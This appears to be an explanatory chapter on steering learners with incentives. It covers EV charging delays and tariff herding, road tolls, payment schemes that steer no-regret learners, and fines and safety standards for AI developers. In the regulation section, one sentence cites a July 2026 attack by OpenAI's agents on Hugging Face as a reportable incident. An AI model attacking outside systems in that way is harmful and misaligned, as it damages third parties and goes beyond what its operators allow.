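The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* deal with this by requiring new private charge points in Great Britain to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds whenever they are about to start charging or change their power. Charge points must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and their maximum delay can be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay each time. It doesn't apply if the charge point has already had an equivalent delay or is providing certain response services to the grid. The rules came into force on 30 June 2022.

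For the 1,000 chargers, the delay turns an instant jump into a rise of about 0.7 MW a minute, which helps the operators who balance the grid from second to second. But all the cars are charging by 00:40, so the peak is still 7 MW. A delay can lower the peak only if it is long compared with the charging time. Each car charges for two hours, so even the 30-minute delay would leave the peak at 7 MW.

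The rule also had a loophole in the owner's right to cancel the delay, which some manufacturers read as permission to switch it off permanently. The UK Government's consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, which closed in February 2026, proposed letting owners cancel the delay for only one charging session at a time. It also proposed extending the delay to heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries, and recommended that appliances restart at random times after a power cut. BEAMA, a trade association for equipment manufacturers, wants the delays kept to a minimum.

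### Peaks in the middle of the night

Smart meters in British homes already show the bunching. Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, reports on 854 homes during a typical week in November 2024, of which 408 had an electric car and charger. Demand spiked at 00:30, when one popular tariff became cheaper, and dropped sharply at 05:30, when the cheap rate ended. The night peak for the whole group was twice the early-evening peak. (The data are half-hourly. A random delay of up to ten minutes averages five, so it would take only about a sixth off the first half-hour.)

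In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) used charging data from 96 homes to simulate two neighbourhood networks. The homes had volunteered to share data, and nearly half had a car charger, compared with about 3 per cent of homes nationally. In the simulations, the night peak overtook the evening peak once about 30 per cent of homes had an electric car. At higher shares, it reached between 2.4 and 4 times the evening peak. The cars' distance from the transformer made almost no difference, which suggests that the timing of charging causes the night peak.

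The best evidence that the tariff itself causes bunching is a randomised experiment in Alberta, reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* by Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024). They divided 202 electric cars into three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home off-peak, a discount of about 19 per cent. Owners in the second earned the same amount for home charging at any hour but let an app schedule it. Owners in the third received no incentive. The researchers then assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers and calculated how far demand exceeded capacity.

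| | Off-peak discount | App scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | down 70% | down 66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours | up 133% | no significant change |
| Highest demand, compared with no incentive | up 24% | down 17% |

The discount worked as intended on each car but made the heaviest loads on the transformer heavier. The overload figures depend partly on the hypothetical capacities the researchers chose, with tight ones made more common, but the last row does not. Bailey and colleagues expect that an hourly price tied to the wholesale market would make the problem worse, because everyone would aim for an even narrower set of cheap hours.

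An operator could instead give different homes different cheap hours, as Rowland suggests. If five groups of 200 cars had cheap rates that began an hour apart, no more than two groups would charge at once, and the peak would be 2.8 MW. Samende and colleagues propose paying the companies that manage charging for spreading demand out, and withholding part of the payment if they exceed a limit based on local conditions. They give no results from running this scheme.

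### Paying owners to hand over control

App scheduling avoids the herding problem because the operator sets the charging times itself instead of steering the charger through a price. The reward only has to persuade the owner to allow this. The owner therefore becomes the follower, and the scheme depends on whether owners join, stay and don't override the schedule.

Owners who join automated charging schemes seem to tolerate them well. In Alberta, they overrode 44 of 5,743 scheduled sessions. *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger tariff on which AI controls the charging, and randomised the payments that encouraged households to sign up. Peak demand in those homes fell by 42 per cent, and all of the reduction moved to cheaper, cleaner hours. Manual overrides accounted for 2.3 per cent of electricity consumption (Energy Transitions Commission, 2025). More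 than half of the households never overrode the schedule, and 85 per cent of those who switched stayed for the 12-month trial (Transport and Energy, *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills*, 2025).

Getting people to join is harder. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) ran an experiment that covered every electric car in a Californian utility's area, whereas earlier trials had mostly studied volunteers. Few owners enrolled, even when offered high payments, and the average effect across all owners was too small to detect. A large effect on participants is therefore a poor guide to the effect across a whole city. Participants may also drop out. In the Alberta trial, 20 of the 70 cars under app scheduling left, compared with 9 of the 70 on the discount, although password faults explain 9 of the 20.

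### The toll that makes selfish routing efficient

On a road, each driver's choice directly slows other drivers, and a toll can charge for that delay. Suppose 1,000 cars travel between two towns each morning. The ring road always takes 45 minutes. The direct road takes 15 + x/20 minutes when x cars use it.

Without a toll, cars move to the direct road until it is no faster than the ring road, at x = 600. To minimise total travel time, the leader would choose x to minimise

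> x(15 + x/20) + 45(1,000 − x).

The slope is 15 + x/10 − 45, which is zero at x = 300. At that point, one more car on the direct road delays each of the 300 others by a twentieth of a minute, or 15 minutes altogether. The right toll is the value of those 15 minutes, which is £3 if drivers value a minute at 20p.

| | Cars on direct road | Minutes on direct road | Minutes on ring road | Total car-minutes |
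|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 600 | 45 | 45 | 45,000 |
| Toll of £3 | 300 | 30 | 45 | 40,500 |

With the toll, drivers on the direct road spend 30 minutes and pay £3, which they consider equivalent to 45 minutes on the ring road. Nobody gains by switching, and total travel time is 10 per cent lower than without the toll.

The drivers are no better off, however. Each one still bears a cost equal to 45 minutes, and the toll operator collects the whole saving of 4,500 minutes as £900 in tolls. Whether drivers benefit depends on how the operator spends the money. The toll also sorts people by how much they will pay to save time. If half the drivers value a minute at 10p and the other half at 30p, the toll has to be £4.50 to keep the direct road at 300 cars, and only the second group will use that road.

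Even the right toll can fail if the vehicles respond identically. Suppose 1,000 automated cars all choose routes based on the previous day's travel times. If the direct road was empty yesterday, it seems to take 15 minutes and cost £3, so every car uses it today and the trip takes 65 minutes. Tomorrow they all avoid it. Total travel time alternates between 65,000 and 45,000 car-minutes and never reaches 40,500. As with the chargers, some randomness would help, such as having only a few cars reconsider their route each day.

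### Vehicles that learn their routes

A learning vehicle can also settle into an existing bad traffic pattern. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial to Efficient* (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between a shorter and a longer route. Two patterns were stable, one with everybody on the shorter route and one with everybody on the longer, because a driver who switched alone would have arrived later. Only one of the two gave the lowest total travel time. After 200 simulated days, an automated vehicle replaced one driver. Every learning algorithm tested found the best choice for that vehicle, which was to take the same route as the human drivers.

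This simulation had no toll. A toll could end the worse pattern if it exceeded what an agent would lose by switching alone. The operator could later remove the toll because the better pattern is also stable.

A developer who writes a vehicle's reward can build the toll into it. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) does this by adding each vehicle's marginal travel time to its reward, meaning the effect of one more vehicle on everyone's total travel time. In the two-road example, that term would be 15 minutes on the direct road, so a car would take the ring road without anybody paying a toll. But its owner would sit in traffic for 45 minutes while others took 30, and would save no toll by doing so. The owner would therefore have good reason to change the setting, if that were possible, or to buy a car that gives less weight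 to other people's travel time.

Calculating a toll also assumes that travellers weigh only time and money. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) provides a useful test of this assumption. Its simulated travellers choose between a free road that takes 45 minutes in light traffic and a toll road that takes 30 minutes and costs HK$30. The experiment then adds a third road that takes 37 minutes and costs HK$34. Unless nearly everyone uses the first toll road, the new one is both slower and more expensive, so travellers who weigh only time and money would ignore it. If adding it changes how many travellers choose the other two roads, a toll calculated on that assumption will be wrong. In a second setting, the first toll road has half the capacity and would take about 41 minutes if half the travellers used it, which makes the new road worth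 using.

### What the meter can't measure

Chargers and cars are easier to steer than most AI systems because the leader can measure what they do. A meter records how much electricity a car took and when, and the supplier can bill for it accordingly, so there is none of the hidden effort that made contracts expensive. British rules require charge points to measure power every second, but only to within 10 per cent. The government has proposed tightening this to about 2 per cent from the end of 2027 because the most valuable grid services need more accurate measurements.

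A meter doesn't record what the owner needs. The Alberta app asked owners for a departure time, but the reward was the same whatever they entered. An owner who leaves at eight could enter six to be safe, and the app would lose two hours when it could have moved the charging. Because the true departure time is private information, the operator would have to pay more for later times to get honest answers.

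A single tariff is also unfair because people's needs differ. Citizens Advice warns about people who need predictable warmth, find digital controls difficult or can't easily change their routines. These people benefit least from a tariff that rewards flexibility. Giving each home different cheap hours would prompt another complaint, because neighbours would pay different prices for electricity at the same time.

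Low override rates may also be misleading, because they are averages over ordinary days. Rowland notes that many more cars than usual might charge on the night before a holiday weekend. Owners worried about a long drive would also be most likely to press the override button that night, and they would all press it at about the same time.

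## Payments that steer agents while they are still learning

A follower that is still learning changes its behaviour from round to round, and its eventual behaviour depends on what happens while it learns. A leader can exploit this with a short, well-timed payment, but it can also misjudge how fast the follower learns. The evidence on such followers consists of theorems and simulations.

In a simple example, two programs repeatedly choose A or B. Each earns 3 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. If the other program plays A with probability p, A is worth 3p and B is worth 2(1 − p), so A is better when p is above 40 per cent. Two similar programs that both start by playing A 30 per cent of the time will tend to learn B, although both would earn more at A. A leader could promise to pay 1 to a program that plays A while the other plays B. This lowers the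 threshold to 25 per cent, so both programs start moving towards A, and the leader can withdraw the promise once they have passed 40 per cent.

The programs may respond much more slowly than the leader expects. Many learning programs compare the total that each action would have earned over all past rounds. After 1,000 rounds in which both programs played B, B's total is 2,000 higher than A's. If the leader then promises a payment of 2.1 for playing A against B, A immediately becomes the better choice, but its total catches up by only 0.1 a round. The programs therefore keep playing B for another 20,000 rounds, and a leader that expected an immediate best response would withdraw the offer long before it worked. A promise of 4 would cut the wait to 1,000 rounds.

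### A payment that ends and one that continues

The promise of 2.1 makes A the better choice whatever the other program does. If the other program plays B, playing A earns 2.1 and playing B earns 2. If it plays A, playing A earns 3 and playing B earns nothing. The leader pays only when one program plays A against B, so once both play A, it pays nothing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the leader has to keep paying for as long as it wants cooperation. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. When both cooperate, either could gain 2 by defecting, so the leader must pay each of them about 2 in every round.

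A cleverer payment scheme would not remove the need for continuing payments if the players are no-regret learners. If they cooperate in nearly every round, either could have averaged almost 5 by always defecting. A no-regret learner must average at least that much in the long run, and the game provides only 3, so the leader has to pay the other 2. The same reasoning applies to any target outcome, so payments can shrink towards zero only if the target is an equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player would gain by departing from it alone.

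This holds for leaders that can only add rewards. A regulator that could fine each defector 2.1 would make cooperation the better choice in every case, and would collect no fines once both players cooperated.

### Why a fixed budget fails and a slowly growing one works

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a leader has to spend to steer players to an equilibrium. It assumes that the leader knows the game and a limit on the players' regret, but nothing else about how they learn. The first version of the paper, from 2023, began this line of research.

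They prove that no fixed total budget is enough. In the coordination game, imagine a leader with 100 to spend and two players who choose B whenever both playing B is an equilibrium under the current promises. To upset that equilibrium, the leader must promise one of them more than 2 for switching to A alone. The players then choose exactly that outcome and collect the money. The leader can afford this fewer than 50 times, after which it cannot promise enough, and the players stay at B for ever. They still count as no-regret learners, because the cost of fewer than 50 bad rounds averages out to nothing over a long game. (In the full proof, the players wait before they start doing this, so that their regret stays within the known limit throughout.)

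Players like these are designed to drain the budget, but ordinary learning programs might well reach A for a fixed sum. The proof shows only that the leader can't guarantee success against every no-regret learner.

A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds does guarantee it. The leader pays a small bonus α to anyone who plays A, plus 2 more if the other player chooses B. Playing A is now better by at least α whatever the other player does, so each round at B adds at least α to a player's regret. If total regret over T rounds is at most √T, each player chooses B in at most √T/α rounds. The leader's average payment to each player is then at most

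> α + 2/(α√T).

A larger bonus costs more in every round but leaves fewer rounds in which the leader has to compensate a player for the other's choice. The two costs balance when the bonus, α, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a bonus of 0.1 keeps the average payment below 0.3. Over 100 million rounds, a bonus of 0.01 keeps it below 0.03. The payments are "vanishing" only on average, since the limit on the total rises from 3,000 to 3 million.

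### When the leader sees only what was played

In a game with several steps, the leader may see the moves the players made but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show the effect of this limit with a version of the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag brings the largest reward, but only if everybody joins in.

There are n players. In most rounds, chance picks one of them to act alone, and that player gets ½ for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), the players instead hunt as a group and choose in turn. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one player chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. A player can't tell whether it is alone or in a group. Always choosing stag is an equilibrium, and it gives each player twice as much as the equilibrium in which everyone chooses hare.

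Suppose everyone is choosing hare. The leader could pay players for choosing stag when alone, but it would have to keep paying after they had all switched. The only payment that would stop is one to a player who goes first in a group hunt and chooses stag, and is followed by a player who chooses hare. For any given player, this chance is n times rarer than acting alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2. With 100 players, that is more than 50 in a game whose top prize is 1. For any fixed cap on a single payment, some game of this kind requires a larger payment.

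If the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T, steering works again, but the guaranteed average payment shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. This problem doesn't arise if the leader can read the players' whole policies, or in a one-step game, where the action played is all there is to see.

Some targets require the leader to advise players as well as pay them. If two players earn 1 for matching and lose 1 for differing, and the leader wants both to choose at random, fading payments can't keep them from settling on a match. Zhang, Farina and colleagues solve this by letting the leader privately recommend an action to each player. The leader can then reward players for following the recommendation, as it would reward any other action.

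### Learning what the players want by paying them

These results assume that the leader knows the players' payoffs. An earlier section described how a leader can find an unknown preference by halving the range of possible values after each offer. This method fails when a learner's choices still reflect old payments, because its response to the current offer does not reveal how it values that offer.

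In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) get around the problem of the learner's memory by having the leader play against the learner. Suppose an agent values one action at 0.7 and another at 0.4, and the leader doesn't know these values. The leader adjusts its payments to keep the agent's total reward low, so it pays less for whichever action the agent favours and more for the other. The agent keeps moving to the action with the higher total. On average, the two actions end up worth the same to the agent, so the payment for the second has averaged about 0.3 more than the payment for the first. The leader can learn this difference but not the values themselves, which it doesn't need because only the difference affects what the agent does.

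Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. With several agents, the leader also sends signals so that it can study each agent in separate rounds. It can then steer the agents towards the outcome that leaves the leader best off after payments. These payments need not fade over time. For example, a leader that gained 10 a round from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would do well to pay the two players a total of 4 a round indefinitely.

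*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to multi-step games in which the leader sees only what happened. The leader learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium and steers towards it, with average payments that shrink roughly as T^(−1/8). This settles a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open, though under an extra assumption about how the players use signals. In one-step games, the method also needs far fewer rounds. With two players and two actions each, the main term in the bound on rounds falls from about 33,000/ε² to 32/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Both figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show the scale of the improvement but not how long learning would take.

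The extra assumption, also made in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, is that each agent has no regret within the rounds that carry any one signal. Yorulmaz and Başar describe agents that learn separately for each signal and resume where they left off when that signal returns. A program that applied what it learned under one signal to another might not satisfy this assumption, and the leader could then infer its payoffs incorrectly.

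Other methods avoid the problem of memory by assuming that the agents' behaviour is already in equilibrium. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, where "no-regret" describes the leader, alternates between incentives that test the agents' preferences and incentives based on the latest estimate. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) adds random variation to the incentives and reduces that variation over time.

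### Agents whose learning rule is unknown

A no-regret learner generally has to take account of its whole history. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards. Many standard training methods work this way, and Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption also fits people, because they give too much weight to recent experience. The leader knows the game and can see the agents' policies, but it knows only that their learning rule is on a finite list.

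In their example, two agents earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather, while a lone hunter gets nothing and a lone gatherer gets 4. Hunting is better only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to hunt. If each agent starts with a 50 per cent chance of hunting and an initial payment raises it to 60 per cent, the agents are probably fast learners. If the payment raises it only to 51 per cent, they are probably slow. The leader can then choose the next payment according to how fast they seem to learn.

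The leader gets only one run with the real agents and cannot reset them. It therefore uses simulations of every rule on the list to plan in advance how it will respond to whatever it observes. The plan maximises

> β × (quality of the final behaviour) − (total payments),

averaged over the rules on the list. A larger β puts more weight on reaching the target. No other plan can improve the result or the cost under one rule without doing worse somewhere else. The guarantee doesn't cover a true learning rule that is missing from the list.

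The plan's success depends only on how the agents behave at the end of the run, so the target need not be an equilibrium. A leader could get players in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate by the last round, but they would drift back to defection once the payments stopped.

### Large populations

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) applies steering to large populations. The leader uses a mean-field model, as one of the earlier tax planners did. In every round it sees the distribution of agents and the path of one agent picked at random. It does not initially know what the agents want or how their actions move them from state to state, so it has to pay them to explore as well as to act as it intends.

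The leader's total shortfall from the best outcome grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the agents have no preferences of their own, its total spending does too. If they do have preferences, only its spending above the amount needed to make the target an equilibrium grows that slowly. For a target that costs each agent 2 a round, the leader has to keep paying each agent 2 a round for ever, the same continuing cost as in the prisoner's dilemma.

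The proof requires agents to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, as well as over the whole game. This rules out the program that went on playing B for 20,000 rounds, because its regret over those rounds would have been high. The model also assumes that crowding changes what agents earn but not how they move between states. In a model of road traffic, for example, a jam could make a trip less rewarding but could not make anyone arrive late.

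### Telling players more

A leader that knows something the players don't might steer them with information instead of payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti et al., 2025) tests this with two investors who can't see whether conditions are good or bad. The leader can, and it sends them a public signal to try to get both to invest in every round.

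Suppose that good and bad conditions are equally likely, and that when both investors invest, each gains 3 in good conditions and loses 5 in bad ones. Investing every round then loses each of them 1 a round on average. No signal changes that average, so neither information alone nor payments that fade can get both to invest every time. Full information would also raise the payments needed. Investors who didn't know the conditions would need only a little over 1 a round, but if they knew when conditions were bad, they would want 5 in those rounds, or 2.5 a round on average.

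Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore use information only once, before the repeated game starts, to give the players a better starting point. If this raises the initial probability of the best action from 50 to 90 per cent, their bound on the players' departures from the target falls by about 28 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The leader must still make regular payments afterwards.

### Steering without payments

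A leader that takes part in the game can steer a learner through its own actions. In the two-by-two game from the first section, the leader plays Up with probability p, and the follower prefers Right when p is below 0.5. The leader's Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to one mixture, is 3.5.

If the leader knows the follower's payoffs, it can approach that value by playing Up slightly less than half the time, with probability p = 0.5 − m, where m is a small margin. A no-regret learner loses 2m each time it plays Left, so if its regret is at most √T, it plays Left at most √T/(2m) times. The leader loses 2 each time this happens, plus m every round because of the margin. As with the bonus α, the best margin shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Over a million rounds, a margin of about 0.03 keeps the leader's average loss per round to about 0.06.

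Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs cannot reach its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, even if it has narrowed the possibilities to two games.

The two-by-two game suggests why. Suppose the follower may instead get 7/3 from Right when the leader plays Down. With that payoff, it prefers Right until p reaches 0.7, and the leader could earn 3.7. But this follower can pretend to have the old payoffs by playing Left whenever p is above 0.5. If the leader tests values of p above 0.5 in only a vanishing share of rounds, pretending adds almost nothing to the follower's average regret, and the leader settles for 3.5. If the leader tests those values in a fixed share of rounds, it loses about 2 in each of those rounds when the follower really does have the old payoffs.

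To escape the dilemma, the leader must either estimate the learner's payoffs well in a vanishing share of the rounds or know something about how the learner updates. The leader can infer many programs' payoffs from their updates. Under one common rule, a learner raises the log-odds of Left over Right by its step size times the difference in payoff. If the step size is 0.1 and the log-odds rise by 0.1 after the leader plays Up, the difference is 1. If the learner has two actions, it can be enough to know that each update improves its payoff against the leader's last move. The leader then watches whether Left becomes more or less likely and searches for the switching point by repeated halving.

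*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* says its leader can learn, unlike the leader in the impossibility result, because it can pay the agents. Payments are part of the reason, but the paper's theorems also limit regret to roughly √T, which restricts how long a learner can pretend, while the impossibility result allows regret to grow at any rate slower than T.

### Looking one learning step ahead

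*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the leader access to the agents' learning process. Its MetaGrad method follows the effect of an incentive through one learning step, whereas the earlier gradient methods follow it through to a finished best response.

Suppose pulling a lever costs an agent 1 and the leader pays x for it. A perfect optimiser would ignore every payment below 1. A learning agent that pulls the lever with probability p has a parameter θ, the log-odds of pulling, and updates it by

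> step size × p(1 − p)(x − 1).

This update changes with x at a rate of step size × p(1 − p), even when x is far below 1. The leader therefore has a slope to follow, although the slope becomes very small if the agent almost never pulls the lever. After the update, the leader lets the agents act again and uses their new behaviour to judge whether the change in incentives improved welfare.

In the simulated Escape Room game, some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10 each. MetaGrad reached the best possible result after costs both with five agents, two of whom must pull (about 26), and with ten agents, five of whom must pull (about 40). The baseline, a leader trained by ordinary reinforcement learning as in the AI Economist, succeeded in one run out of eight. That run used the same random seed the researchers had used when searching for good settings. Like the platform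 that learned alongside its sellers, the baseline was scored before the agents had adapted to its incentives. MetaGrad had to keep paying the lever-pullers slightly more than 1 because pulling was never in their own interest.

Yang and colleagues also set taxes in a smaller version of the house-building economy. Over four runs, MetaGrad produced higher welfare, measured as equality times productivity, than both US federal rates and their own version of the AI Economist. Unlike the original AI Economist, their version never overtook the federal rates in the long run, so it may have been a weak baseline.

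One run shows the danger of looking only one step ahead. Early in training, MetaGrad taxed skilled workers so heavily that incomes became almost equal and measured welfare rose sharply. The workers had not yet learned that effort no longer paid. When they did, production collapsed, and it recovered only after MetaGrad changed the taxes. The collapse did no real harm in a simulation, but a government that adjusted taxes this way would have caused a recession.

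The method also needs the agents' internal parameters and gradients. A leader without access to them could train models to imitate the agents' behaviour, but its own gradient would then be only as accurate as those models.

### Learners that resist, and learners that get exploited

An agent might add random noise to its updates so that the leader can't infer its payoffs from them. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that this only delays a leader that knows the update rule, because the leader can repeat each action until the noise averages out. The pretending follower does better, and so does the patient agent in the section on contracts, which refuses good offers so that it looks expensive.

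Agents that share their income could also exploit the payments. In the coordination game, one could play A and the other B so that the leader has to compensate the agent playing A. With a payment of 2.1, they would earn less this way than the 6 they would earn between them by both playing A. But if the leader raised the promised payment to 7 to speed up learning, they would earn more by playing different actions. This would break the no-regret assumption, since the agent playing B gives up at least 3 in every round, but agents that share their income have no reason to satisfy that assumption. The risk is greatest in the games with several steps, where the leader has to promise ever larger payments.

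A leader can also exploit a learner's memory. In the two-by-two game, suppose the follower always picks the action with the best record so far. The leader plays Down for the first half of the game, and the follower learns to play Right. The leader then switches to Up, but the follower keeps playing Right until Left's record catches up, which takes the whole second half. The leader gets 3 per round in the first half and 4 in the second, an average of 3.5. The follower has no regret, because either action, played throughout, would have earned it one half on average. This strategy only matches the Stackelberg value here, but according to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a leader can get more than that value from learners of this type.

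A learner with low regret over every stretch of rounds would have switched to Left soon after the leader changed to Up. But its quick reactions also reveal its preferences. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite a result by Brown and colleagues suggesting that a leader can learn the payoffs of this kind of learner and steer it.

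## Regulators that set standards, fines and liability for AI developers

A regulator can't write the reward used to train an AI system, but it can change what the developer earns from selling the system. This puts one leader-follower problem inside another. The regulator sets a standard or a fine, the developer decides how to train its system in response, and the system learns whatever the training rewards. Nearly all the research is theory and simulation, and it deals mainly with the developer. It usually assumes that spending more on safety makes a system safer.

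### What a fine deters

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of 3 per cent, or €300 million, for breaking a safety rule. If it expects the regulator to detect one breach in ten, the expected fine is €30 million. A firm that cares only about expected profit will break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than €30 million. To deter a breach worth €100 million, the regulator would have to raise the fine to €1 billion or the chance of detection to one in three.

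The two remedies have different side effects. Bigger fines make concealment more attractive as well as compliance. At a fine of €300 million, the firm would pay up to €15 million to reduce its chance of detection from 10 to 5 per cent. At €1 billion, it would pay up to €50 million. A regulator that raises fines may therefore also need to inspect more.

The figure of 3 per cent comes from the EU AI Act. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a ceiling, and the Commission has to take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The power took effect in August 2026. By early October the Commission had hardly had time to investigate a developer, hear its defence and impose a fine, so developers have no enforcement record from which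 to judge their chances of detection. (National authorities can impose fines of up to 7 per cent for practices that the Act bans outright.)

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer made a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a year's withdrawal would cost it up to €2 billion in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. This threat may matter more to a large developer than the fine does.

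The chance of detection depends partly on what firms report. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this duty has important limits and argues that authorities should interpret it according to its purpose, so that events like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are reported.

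A firm that reports its own breach turns a 10 per cent chance of a fine into a near certainty. If the fine is €300 million either way, the firm is better off staying silent. The regulator could promise to fine firms that come forward slightly less than €30 million, which is the expected fine for staying silent. This would deter almost as many breaches as before, because the expected fine for a breach would hardly change, and the regulator would learn about the breaches that still happened.

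### A weak standard for the wrong firm

Several companies usually contribute to an AI product. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for hospitals or law firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove that a weak safety standard for only the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe than no standard. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published the paper.

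In the simplest version of their game, a generalist firm brings the technology to safety level g at a cost of g². A specialist then raises the safety level to s, at a cost of (s − g)². Customers value safety, so the product earns revenue equal to s. Suppose the firms split this revenue equally.

Without a standard, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the extra revenue it brings in. The generalist stops at a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.188.

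Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the market already achieves. The generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist's share of revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.240, so it still prefers complying to giving up. The generalist earns 0.245 without spending anything. Without the standard, doing nothing would not have been worthwhile for the generalist, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25.

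The table gives the results of several standards when the firms split revenue equally.

| Standard for the generalist | Standard for the final product | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
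| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard just above 0.375 does the most damage, cutting final safety by a quarter. Below that level, the generalist earns more by continuing to invest, so the standard has no effect. A standard above 0.5 raises safety, but the generalist contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, some weak standard backfires. They also give an example in which the firms negotiate the split after the regulator announces a standard of 0.49. The generalist ends up with 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety again falls to 0.49. In a fuller model, where the firms also invest in performance, they simulated 105,651 pairs of standards and again found a range that reduced safety. Regulating both firms can still reduce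 safety if the generalist's standard is too low, but regulating only the generalist never does in their model.

### When both firms gain from a standard

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms profit from standards that restrict their options because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Their joint profit is highest if each contributes 0.5, but a firm that does so alone pays the full cost and gives half the revenue to its partner. Under the two standards, each firm can count on the other to contribute. Laufer and colleagues show that, in the simple game, raising both firms' safety levels slightly above what they would choose without regulation always leaves both better off.

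LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide to the firms and people involved in AI, advises policymakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent a harm. Laufer disagrees with this kind of advice in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He compares it to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing from their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He argues that policymakers should ask what each firm needs to contribute and how a rule for one will change what the others do. The model supports his view when one firm's safety efforts can replace another's. If only one firm can prevent a particular harm, the other has no effort to cut back, and LawAI's advice is sound.

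The finding that a weak standard can backfire also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would invest without a standard, so a weak one could not make things worse. The finding is therefore more relevant to faults that customers notice, such as errors in a summary of a patient's notes, than to harm to people who never bought the product. Both firms gain from strict standards only because safer products earn them more.

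The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone. But Laufer points out that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If it can't fix them either, a standard that applies only to the specialist may push it out of the market.

Finally, the firms in the model can agree only on how to split revenue. If they could sign a contract requiring each to contribute 0.5, they could reach the outcome in the last row of the table without a regulator. Such a contract would require measuring each firm's safety work, but so would the regulator's standards.

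### Negotiating the price after the model is built

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain, with one provider and several competing firms, but does not find that standards backfire. In its model, minimum standards for either the provider or the firms increase investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost formula and to how they treat competition and bargaining.

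The timing of the bargaining may be the main reason. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the split before the generalist invests, so the generalist can cut its safety work without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, when its customers can see what they are buying.

In the earlier example, the standard no longer backfires if the generalist builds its model before the firms agree on a fee. Suppose they then fix the fee at half of what the product will earn after the specialist's costs. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own safety work, so it adds 0.5. The generalist still contributes 0.25, and final safety is 0.75. Under a weak standard of 0.70, the generalist keeps investing because cutting its contribution to zero would save 0.063 in costs but reduce its fee from 0.25 to 0.105. Under a strict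 standard of 1, it would raise its contribution to 0.33, because a safer model would save the specialist more work.

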